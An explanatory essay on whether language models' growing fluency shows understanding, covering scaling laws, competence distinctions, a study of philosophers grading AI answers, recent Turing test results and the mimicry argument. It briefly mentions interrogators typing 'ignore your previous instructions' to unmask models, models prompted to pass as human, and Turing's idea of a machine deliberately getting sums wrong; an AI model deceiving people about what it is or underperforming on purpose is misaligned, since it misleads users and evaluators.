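# Does greater fluency in language models settle whether they understand?

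## What scaling improves and what the doubts are about

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text and then, in most cases, train further to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. Since about 2018, developers have scaled these models up by giving them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training text and more computation. Over the same period, the models' writing has gone from barely coherent to hard to distinguish from a competent person's. Whether the models understand what they write is a separate question, and philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about both the answer and whether further scaling could settle it.

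*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 480 researchers who work on language processing. Of these, 51 per cent agreed that some model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense, given enough data and computing power, and 49 per cent disagreed.

### How developers make a language model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "To be or not to", most of the probability should fall on "be". To write, the system picks a token from that distribution,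 adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token in existing text. It assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a program compares them with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network's parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or marks which sentences are true. The result is a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions or holding a conversation.

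Developers therefore train it again. They feed it sample instructions paired with good responses. They also ask people to rank its outputs, then adjust its parameters to favour the preferred outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For "reasoning" models they add training that rewards success on problems, and the model learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This later training is more than superficial, because it changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*).

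Language models are pretrained only to predict the next word, and people often conclude that they therefore cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores later training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, in which simple pressures to survive and reproduce led to territorial defence and social bonds. Rejecting the inference removes a bad argument against understanding, but it does not show that language models understand.

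### What the scaling law measures

The best-known early measurement of what size buys comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages, tested them on pages held back from training, and found that the results fell close to a simple curve:

L(N) = (Nc/N)^a, with a ≈ 0.076 and Nc ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

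N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. Nc is a fitted constant with no deeper meaning. L is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the test text. The loss would be zero if the model always put all its probability on the right token, and about 10.8 if it guessed uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in the study's vocabulary.

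Increasing the number of parameters, N, tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^-0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of 16 per cent. Doubling N cuts the loss by only 5 per cent, and halving the loss takes roughly nine thousand times as many parameters. The formula gives a model with 1.5 billion parameters a loss of about 2.30, which means that the model typically assigns the right token a probability of about one in ten. At 15 billion parameters, the loss is 1.93 and the typical probability is about one in seven.

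These gains are small for such large increases in resources, but they came steadily enough that developers could plan around them. The curve holds only if there is enough training data, and Kaplan and colleagues expected it to flatten before the loss reached zero. Later work makes more limited claims for the law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which the loss does not fall, and calls the law a local empirical model because different experiments give different slopes.

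The loss measures error in predicting text, which critics overlook when they complain that models have no relation to error at all. But it doesn't measure whether the text is true. If the held-back pages include a forum post that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, a model that gives "Sydney" a high probability at that point scores well, and one that favours "Canberra" scores badly. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that the training objective rewards plausible continuations, whether or not the resulting claims are correct.

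As a model's loss falls and it predicts text better, it can also become more accurate about the world. Most of what people write about Australia's capital is right, so a model that predicts such text well will usually produce the right city. Researchers have to test the trained model to find out how much accuracy it gains this way and on which subjects, because they can't calculate this from the formula. Later training also ties the model's answers somewhat to facts about the world, since human raters can mark down answers they recognize as false.

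### Knowing a language and using it

Mahowald and colleagues divide linguistic ability into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is getting the form of a language right. For example, an English speaker knows that "blick" could be a word and "bnick" could not, and that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are" even though the singular "cabinet" is next to the verb. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a changing situation, and working out what other people have in mind.

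The case for the split comes from studies of the brain. The areas that respond when people read or listen to sentences respond little or not at all when the same people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) goes further, proposing that the brain's language system produces only shallow understanding on its own, and that deep understanding requires it to send information to other systems.

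Treating language and thought as a single ability leads people to assume, wrongly, that whatever is good at language must be good at thought, or that whatever is bad at thought must be a poor model of language. On the evidence they had, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly mastered the forms of English. One model trained on roughly as many words as a child might hear scored 86 per cent on a test of grammatical contrasts, where people score 89. Functional competence was patchy and improved less consistently with scale. Models could handle the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" yet have trouble inferring that, if the syntax is better, so are the semantics.

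Those verdicts are now out of date. GPT-3 had trouble adding three-digit numbers and GPT-4 had trouble multiplying long ones, but the models of 2026 have produced computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures. The distinction is still useful because it explains why nobody should infer reasoning from good prose alone. It may not apply neatly to machines, though. Brains keep the two kinds of competence separate, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats it as an open question whether networks do. Functional competence also concerns only what a system can do, and some people require more than that before they will say it understands.

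### What people mean by understanding

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other computes half the acceleration of gravity times the square of the time, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76 per cent right. Someone who equates understanding with test results will say the first program understands falling objects better, while someone who cares about how a program works inside will choose the second, because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

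One sense of "understanding" is reliable use, in which a system understands a subject if it performs well across it, including on new cases. The requirement to handle new cases counts against the table, which gives no answer for a time it does not list.

Understanding can also mean having a correct internal model. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding this way, as based on concepts that carry causal knowledge and let people predict, explain and consider what would have happened otherwise. They illustrate this with the progression from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses to Newton's gravity, each account more compact than the last. They leave open whether a vast system of correlations could provide the same abilities without such concepts, and whether that would count as a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. In this sense of the word, a good test score is only evidence of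 understanding.

A stricter reader may require a system to have some contact with what its words are about. Chen and colleagues discuss this as a requirement on the system's history, which must somehow connect the word "strawberry" to strawberries. Philosophers call whatever makes this connection "grounding". Some think the people who wrote the training text supply enough grounding, while others think a system needs senses and a body, or an intention to communicate.

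Understanding can also involve responsibility for what one says. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Paul Boghossian's demanding account of inference, on which a thinker must take the premises to justify the conclusion. On this account, a system that only moves from premises to conclusion, however reliably, has not inferred anything. Some authors would add conscious experience, which Chen and colleagues treat as an optional further requirement.

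### Ways of being wrong

Much of the disagreement is about error. If a system understands something, it should be able to get that thing wrong, but people mean very different things by "wrong". The senses below are ordered from least to most demanding. This ordering is the reference's own, and it isn't strict.

Suppose a greenhouse was at 31 degrees at noon, but the thermometer on its wall read 21. A witness who was inside testifies that it was 21. A language model, drafting the day's report from the gardener's notes, also writes 21.

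All of them fail to meet a standard. Someone with a better instrument can compare 21 with 31 and mark the report wrong, whatever produced the figure. A misprint in an almanac and a wrong answer on a benchmark are errors of the same kind, and the loss in the scaling law measures this kind of error.

Misrepresentation requires something more, an internal state that is about something and is wrong about it. The witness meets this condition because she has a false belief about the greenhouse. The thermometer is a less clear case. A bubble has split its column of liquid, which is behaving as physics requires, and the column is about temperature only because people built it and read it that way. Philosophers call this borrowed aboutness derived intentionality, which a printed page also has, and distinguish it from the original intentionality of a belief. With the model, the dispute is over whether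 some pattern of activity inside it represented the greenhouse's temperature and had the wrong value, or whether "21" was merely a likely token at that point. Millière and Buckner insist that error must be possible here, because a state that could never be incorrect would be a causal effect and not a representation.

Another ability is self-correction, in which a system detects its own mistake and changes what it does. The thermometer on the wall cannot do this, though one with extra sensors and a comparison circuit might. The witness remembers that she had to take off her coat and revises her figure. The model, when told to check its draft, may find a line in the notes that gives 31 and replace the number. This looks much more like the witness's correction than anything the wall thermometer does. The thermometer with extra sensors is a reason for caution, however, because it also finds and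 repairs a fault, and few people would say it understood the fault.

Answerability is the most demanding relation. It requires that being wrong count against the system by a standard the system holds itself to. The witness gave her word, so once she learns that it was 31, she has to withdraw her claim and perhaps wonder what else she has misremembered. The thermometer has no such obligation, and its owner throws it away. The model can apologize gracefully, but it is hard to say what would show that the apology expresses a standard of its own and doesn't just resemble apologies in its training text. A practical version of this problem arose in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses. A tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility. The ruling settled who was liable but left open whether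 a machine could ever hold itself to a standard.

### What people conclude from scale

Some people think that scaling answers the doubts. Mitchell and Krakauer record the slogan "Scale is all you need", which is attractive because so many confident lists of things that models cannot do have gone out of date. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted in *Beyond World Models* (2025), conceded in 2023 that there was no agreed test for real understanding, but he was still comfortable saying that language models understand the world to some extent because they build sufficiently complex models of it. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) offers a definition that would support Ng. A system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects stably to the thing itself and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn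 argues that current systems often meet this standard, although their understanding is "fractured" and only weakly unified.

Others think that scaling is irrelevant because more text or more parameters could not provide what models lack. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle. A model can use the word correctly, but it has never had the sensation and can link the word only to other words. They also quote an opinion piece which says that a machine trained on text would not come close to human intelligence even if the training went on "until the heat death of the universe". Related arguments deny that anyone could learn meaning from the form of language alone. People who hold this view don't think better scores answer their objection. But they need to explain what is missing, and if it is senses or the ability to act, developers can try to add them.

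Another view is that scaling strengthens the doubts, because stronger models make fewer of the mistakes that would expose a lack of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer describe an early model, BERT, that came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the answer options helped predict the correct choice. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT did little better than guessing. Larger models can pick up far subtler cues, so a test that works well for people may reveal less about a machine.

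Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, come close to this view with the case of a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model scores 95 per cent on a diagnostic benchmark, but she needs to know whether it is right about this patient, so she would like to see its record on similar cases. Which cases are similar depends on the causes of the disease, which she is still trying to find. She therefore has to ask how the model reached its answer. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the answer typically comes from many mechanisms of uneven quality working in parallel, so a correct diagnosis may rest on poor mechanisms, and a wrong one may be given even when a sound mechanism was at work, because the others outweighed it.

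Language models have changed since most of these positions took shape. Many of the most powerful models now take in images and sound as well as text, as Keller and Eisenmann note, so arguments about text-only systems no longer describe them exactly. They also use tools. Software carries out the searches or calculations that a model's output requests and feeds the results back into its input. Lin cites a genetics benchmark on which a model connected to scientific databases scored 0.83, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Models have also improved quickly on long practical tasks. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic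 reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which still fell short on well over half of the projects. Added training, tools and better software around the model all contribute to such results, so the rise does not measure the effect of parameter count alone.

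## Philosophers who rated the machine higher and doubted it more

Better performance does not always persuade people that a machine understands. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed sixteen philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025. Each year the participants discussed AI in an interview and graded answers to philosophical questions without knowing who or what had written them. By 2025 they rated a language model's answers above those of philosophy professors, but in interviews that year they denied more firmly than before that such a system could think philosophically.

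### What the participants did

Every year, each participant proposed at least two questions that seemed likely to distinguish a human's answer from a machine's. The group reviewed the proposals and agreed on a common list. One question asked for a rigorous argument that people have free will. Another asked the writer to describe what pain feels like and then consider whether the description had captured it. Eleven professors each answered one question, picked at random. An OpenAI model answered every question, and the researchers used a newer model each year, first GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, then GPT-4.5.

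The participants then graded the mixed answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, coherence, argumentative rigour, philosophical depth and originality, using a rubric they had written together. These are the average marks:

| Year | Model | Machine | Professors | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | +0.44 |

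The professors' marks rose by nearly half a point, although the same eleven people wrote the answers each year. Perhaps the graders became more generous, or the new questions suited the professors better. The machine's score relative to the professors' is therefore a safer measure than its raw score, and it gained about one point on them in two years. In 2025 it was ahead on all six qualities, including depth (4.1 to 3.7). Its lead was widest in coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and narrowest in originality (3.8 to 3.6).

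In interviews in 2023, a professor of aesthetics dismissed ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot", and another participant said people in his circle considered it cheating to use AI for philosophy. A year later, most participants treated it as a useful assistant. One had it collect philosophers' definitions of the sublime, then compared them herself. On a questionnaire about AI's philosophical abilities, the group's attitudes improved in 2024 and dipped in 2025, when objections of principle became more prominent.

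A professor of metaphysics put one such objection in terms of Kant's "thing-in-itself", the reality he thought lay beyond all possible experience. A model could analyse the idea, she said, but could not feel cut off from that reality, as people do when life frustrates them. In her view, it has no real philosophical problems because it has no world. For her, understanding requires contact with what the words are about. Another participant had tried to derive an absurdity from a model's argument for free will. The model repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory, and he concluded that it did not feel the "pressure" of an argument. His complaint is closer to the view that understanding requires responsibility for what one says.

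### How much the results can bear

The study had only sixteen participants, and nine of them were students when it began, so undergraduates were grading professors. All had to be fluent in Chinese, and the results may not carry over to philosophers elsewhere. The paper's text and table give different dropout counts. According to the text, two people left in 2024 and two more in 2025, which would leave twelve. The table shows fourteen in the final year, because a professor who missed 2024 came back.

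Meng and colleagues report no significance tests and no measure of how much the graders disagreed, and they describe the data analysis as ongoing. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a lead of 0.2 in originality is more than noise. The team published a later version in the proceedings of a 2026 workshop. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, summarizes it for the philosophy news site Daily Nous and also mentions no tests.

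The professors were each paid 40 yuan a year, about six dollars, so they may not have done their best work. The model answered every question, but there were at most eleven human answers a year, so the two sets of marks may not have covered the same questions equally.

The graders may sometimes have guessed which answers came from the model. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-3 imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell the imitations from human writing more often than chance would predict, though less reliably than expected. Meng and colleagues do not report asking their graders to guess. But graders who recognized the machine and disliked it would presumably have marked it down, so recognition probably does not explain the 2025 result.

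The interviews have a different weakness, since the interviewers' script suggested some of the answers. It included a question about which of AI's limitations were matters of principle, with "lack of intentionality" and "embodied experience" as examples, and a request for a metaphor for AI, with "mirror" as an example. Meng and colleagues sum up the majority's final view by quoting a participant who calls AI an excellent "mirror". They also don't quote any participant from two different years, so readers cannot follow one person's change of mind. The professor's "parrot" metaphor was already a complaint about understanding in 2023, so the shift looks less sharp than the paper's three-stage account suggests.

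### Did the philosophers move the goalposts?

Weinberg mentions "defensive goalpost-moving", or replacing a test with a harder one after somebody has passed it, as one possible interpretation. The accusation is somewhat plausible because the participants had chosen questions meant to expose a machine and had written the rubric themselves, including depth and originality as criteria. When the machine did well, they did not conclude that it could do philosophy. In the workshop version, Meng and colleagues call this a failure to calibrate expectations, meaning that the participants' settled beliefs about AI did not change as its performance improved.

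On a kinder reading, the better answers helped the participants find out what they had cared about all along. Until machines could write philosophy well, nobody needed to decide whether good philosophy was a property of the text or of the thinking behind it. Meng and colleagues lean this way, suggesting that the rubric missed things the participants valued but had not spelled out, such as authenticity and the courage to commit to a value. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, offers a way to make sense of such a change. He treats understanding as a concept that can change as people extend it from one field to another, in this case from humans to generative AI. Kaufman (2026), writing on the blog Leiter Reports, likewise objects to judging philosophy only by its conclusions and ignoring how someone reached them.

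Weinberg suspects that both readings are partly right, and the participants' remarks support this. Some of their criticisms were about the texts. One participant said in 2024 that the model's supposed syntheses merely spliced concepts together. The man who had attacked the argument for free will said in 2025 that its answers always stayed inside a given framework and never questioned it. Yet the model beat the professors on depth, and an answer could earn the top mark for depth if it "powerfully challenges the foundations of the question itself". An answer could also earn that mark by engaging closely with the philosophical tradition, so the score does not refute him outright. But anyone who says the texts are shallow or derivative has to explain why blind graders preferred them.

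His complaint about arguing under pressure holds up better, because nobody graded how the model responded to repeated objections. The researchers started a new session for each question, and the graders saw single answers. The grades don't address the Kant scholar's objection, because it concerns the author's experience and the rubric covers only the text.

The order of events also weakens the accusation. According to Meng and colleagues, the interviews came before the grading each year, so the participants in 2025 were not explaining away a defeat they had just seen. Nobody had yet graded GPT-4.5's answers for the study. The latest result was the near tie of 2024, and the paper does not report that the participants had learned even that. They might have noticed the improvement when they used AI themselves.

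It can also be reasonable to give a text a high mark and then trust it less on learning that a machine wrote it. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) argues that authorship is evidence, because a reader has better reason to take a text seriously if a respected colleague worked to find the right words than if the colleague merely approved a model's draft. This would justify some caution about machine-written philosophy, but it falls well short of showing that a machine cannot understand philosophy. The reason for caution could also weaken if models built up a good record.

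Some philosophers have already accepted work written largely by AI, knowing its origin. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein explains how *Philosophy & Public Affairs* came to publish an article written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude. Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts, so a human still vouched for the result. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, goes much further and expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research.

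### What would tell the two readings apart

One way to tell whether critics have changed their criterion is to record it before the result is known. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) reports interviews with philosophers who found models too neutral, detached, servile and incurious to be good partners in thought. A better model could fix all of these faults. If it did, and the same philosophers then said their real objection was that the model lacked a body, it would be fair to accuse them of moving the goalposts.

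The prediction market question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* is an example of a test set in advance. Its author planned to recruit three judges with philosophical training to rank an AI's idea against three from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Success would answer someone who doubts that machines can have impressive ideas, but not the Kant scholar, who would need to say beforehand what, if anything, could change her mind.

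Researchers could also test how much the label matters by telling one group of graders that a text was written by a professor and another group that the same text was written by a machine. If the second group gave lower marks for originality, the graders would be judging more than the text. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, whose judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, covers only half of this comparison because the judges know that the essays are primarily AI-generated. The organizers will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

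It also helps if some humans could fail the criterion. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), someone objects to calling what language models report "beliefs", and the speaker replies that people's beliefs aren't clearly defined or stable either. The remark about Kant can be checked the same way. Many competent Kant scholars have presumably never felt cut off from the thing-in-itself. If the professor would still say they understand Kant, she doesn't really require the feeling; otherwise her standard is severe, but she is applying it evenly.

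This check has a limit, because every human automatically meets some requirements, such as having a living body. Such a requirement could still be correct, but whoever proposes it needs to argue that understanding depends on it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, tries to do better for responsibility by stating conditions that researchers could use to test whether an AI system is committed to a norm.

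### What language researchers thought in 2022

At least one of the philosophers' doubts was common before the models became so good. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the survey in which respondents split 51 to 49 over whether a text-only model could ever understand language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Only 36 per cent of those who took a side thought text-only tests could, in principle, measure how well a model understands.

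Almost two thirds of these respondents already thought that good written answers could not settle whether a model understands. They were language researchers, mostly in the United States and Europe, so their view cannot show that the sixteen Chinese-speaking philosophers kept their standards unchanged. But it does show that people held this view before there were impressive scores to explain away. Some respondents apparently thought that a model could learn to understand from text even though no written test could show that it had. More respondents, 67 per cent, agreed that a model could understand if it also had access to such things as images, sensors or the means to act.

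A more representative sample might well have produced a majority against the view that a text-only model could understand, rather than an even split. Although 480 people completed the survey, the percentages cover only the 327 who had recently written at least two papers for the field's main venues, about 5 per cent of everyone who qualified. Americans made up 58 per cent of the sample but only 35 per cent of the membership of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body. Respondents in the United States were far more likely than those in Europe to say that such a model could understand (61 per cent compared with 31), and men were more likely to say so than women (58 per cent compared with 37).

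Michael and colleagues also asked survey respondents whether scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing. Respondents guessed on average that 47 per cent of their colleagues would agree, but only 17 per cent did. The performance of later models is direct evidence about whether scaling is enough. It is less direct evidence on the survey's question about understanding, because Michael and colleagues deliberately left the word undefined and told people to answer according to how they thought the field should use it.

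## The Turing test passed in 2025

The mathematician Alan Turing had the same trouble with the word "think" that Michael and colleagues had with "understand". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game that a machine could win or lose regardless of what people meant by the word. Language models won a standard version of the game in experiments first reported in 2025, and people disagree about how much the win matters.

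### Turing's game

A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version people now call the Turing test, the machine competes against a human of either sex, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

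Typing hides voices and bodies, but the interrogator can still ask about almost anything. Turing's examples include a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The interrogator asks for 34957 plus 70764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds before answering 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he writes later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately get some sums wrong.

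Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. He did not claim that this would prove the machine could think. He considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but expected people to start talking about thinking machines as their use of the word "think" changed.

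Turing did argue that success should count for something. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by the same standard, we couldn't know that other people think, and that we get round this difficulty with the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He also imagined an examiner asking the sonnet's author whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The author replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Examiners use such questions to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and Turing thought that a machine which kept answering this well would persuade most doubters.

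### What happened when people played it

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, which typically ran to only eight messages.

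Every language model received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, with some background such as recent news. In some games the researchers also told the model to adopt a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona, and the two models that used it, after trying out five prompts and seven models. For comparison they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the AI system over the real person:

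| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMA 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMA 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators are no better than chance at picking the human. In both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human more often than they picked the real person. LLaMA's pass among the undergraduates is less secure. They picked the human in 55 per cent of 108 games, too few games to rule out a true rate of 60 per cent. ELIZA's low scores show that interrogators were not simply guessing.

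Turing's forecast set a much lower threshold, a machine winning 30 per cent of games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA passed that threshold overall without a persona, and ELIZA nearly reached it with the Prolific participants.

Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings and experiences in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo. The few who typed nonsense, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were right most often. Interrogators also did well when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Some, including one who wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude", chose ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave as they expected a chatbot to.

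Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a further study in which 205 Prolific participants played 396 fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMA won 56 per cent. ELIZA won 17 per cent, so the extra time may have helped people identify it as a machine, but it did not help them identify GPT-5 or LLaMA.

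A Finnish experiment from May 2026 had a similar result. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected judges to beat chance, because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Thirty-six judges put questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. A sample this small could easily miss a modest ability to tell the two apart. But the judges were also usually wrong when they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They did so in 23 exchanges, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and unsure in 6.

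Jones and Bergen had worried that models could not work out on their own what would look human. Segersven and Henttonen therefore had a model write the persona instructions, which included using incomplete sentences, hesitating slightly and forgetting details. They added only a rule that the model's answers should match the human's in length, which may have helped the model.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) extended the method beyond conversation in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on tasks that included captioning pictures, associating words and estimating colours.

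### How much a pass counts for

Hardly any interrogators in these games examined the witnesses, so Turing's comparison with an oral examination does not fit the games well. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing" by an expert looking for weaknesses. Most of Jones and Bergen's games were friendly conversations, and a system could do well in those but still fail when pressed about its sonnet.

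The effect of the persona also shows that the score is a poor measure of understanding. GPT-4.5's success rate was 36 per cent without the persona and 73 per cent with it, yet the network was the same in both conditions and presumably understood no more about the world when it used slang. Either the lower score understated the model's abilities, or the higher one depended a good deal on style.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, which explains how a machine can beat real people at seeming human. They deny that simple tricks could fully explain the result, since the machine has to seem more human than the person it is up against. But that person had no instructions about how to sound, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

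Segersven and Henttonen object that critics who speak of "surface mimicry" underrate how much competence fluent conversation takes. In earlier games of this kind, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the majority. A system that can pass has picked up many unwritten habits of Finnish life. If understanding means reliable use, the system has some understanding of how Finns talk. It is less clear whether it also understands what they talk about. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

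### The mimicry argument

Under Turing's polite convention, people would treat machines as they treat each other. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) offer a reason not to do so in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They would assume that aliens who behaved in sophisticated ways were conscious, because it would be implausibly lucky for humans to be the only conscious beings. They would not assume this of machines designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. Schwitzgebel applies the same reasoning to linguistic understanding in his book manuscript *AI and Consciousness*.

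His standard example of mimicry is a pair of butterflies. Monarchs are toxic, and predators avoid their wing pattern. Viceroys have a similar pattern because it deters the same predators, so anyone who knows this needs other evidence to tell whether a viceroy is toxic. A language model's text corresponds to the wing pattern. A person's sensible reply normally shows that the person understood the question. But developers train a network to produce text that resembles what people write, and this training could explain a sensible reply whether or not the network understood anything.

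The argument removes a reason to believe that a model understands, but gives no reason to believe that it doesn't. Schwitzgebel thinks sceptics often miss this difference and conclude too much.

The argument also does not apply to every machine. A calculator is not a mimic, because its makers built it to follow the rules of arithmetic, not to resemble a person doing sums. Current language models fall somewhere between the two, because developers pretrain them on human text but also reward them for being right. Schwitzgebel accepts that the argument applies less straightforwardly to them, but he still thinks pretraining best explains why they sound human. The argument applies very directly to a Turing test, where the prompt tells the model to pass as a person.

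Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should change a probability, shows how much is at stake. Write U for "the system understands" and F for "the system is fluent":

P(U | F) = P(F | U) P(U) / [P(F | U) P(U) + P(F | not U) P(not U)]

As an invented example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems understand, so a system chosen at random has a 0.2 probability of understanding. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the systems that understand are fluent, which makes 190. If only 1 per cent of the other 800 are fluent, that adds 8, and a fluent system has a probability of 190/198, or about 0.96, of understanding. But if imitation is so good that 90 per cent of the 800 are fluent, that adds 720, and the probability is 190/910, or about 0.21, barely higher than the original 0.2.

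So the strength of fluency as evidence of understanding depends on how often a system that doesn't understand would be fluent anyway. If a system can be fluent without understanding, scaling should make fluency more common among systems that don't understand. Scaling could therefore improve a model's conversation while making that conversation weaker evidence of understanding.

Defenders of the models can reply that the figure of 90 per cent assumes a system could talk this well without understanding, which is what the two sides disagree about. Nobody can measure the figure, because they would first have to know which fluent systems do not understand. Almost everyone agrees that ELIZA understands nothing, but it lost more than three quarters of its games, so it is little help. A lookup table with a reply to every possible conversation would be fluent, but nobody could build one. Perhaps predicting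 human text this well requires an internal model of what the text is about, in which case 1 per cent could be nearer the truth.

The reply is fair, but it applies equally to the figure of 1 per cent. Someone who thinks the two figures equally likely should average them to 45.5 per cent, which makes 364 fluent systems among the 800. The probability that a fluent system understands is then 190/554, or about 0.34. Averaging the two final answers, 0.96 and 0.21, would wrongly give 0.58. On these numbers, someone undecided about imitation should count fluency as weak evidence of understanding.

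Better evidence would have to come from a test on which mimics do badly. Take the pessimistic case again, with 190 fluent systems that understand and 720 that do not, and suppose that 80 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second pass a further test. Then 152 systems that understand and 72 that do not would pass, so a system that passes has a probability of about 0.68 of understanding. Such a test is hard to find, since developers can train the next model on whatever test people agree to trust.

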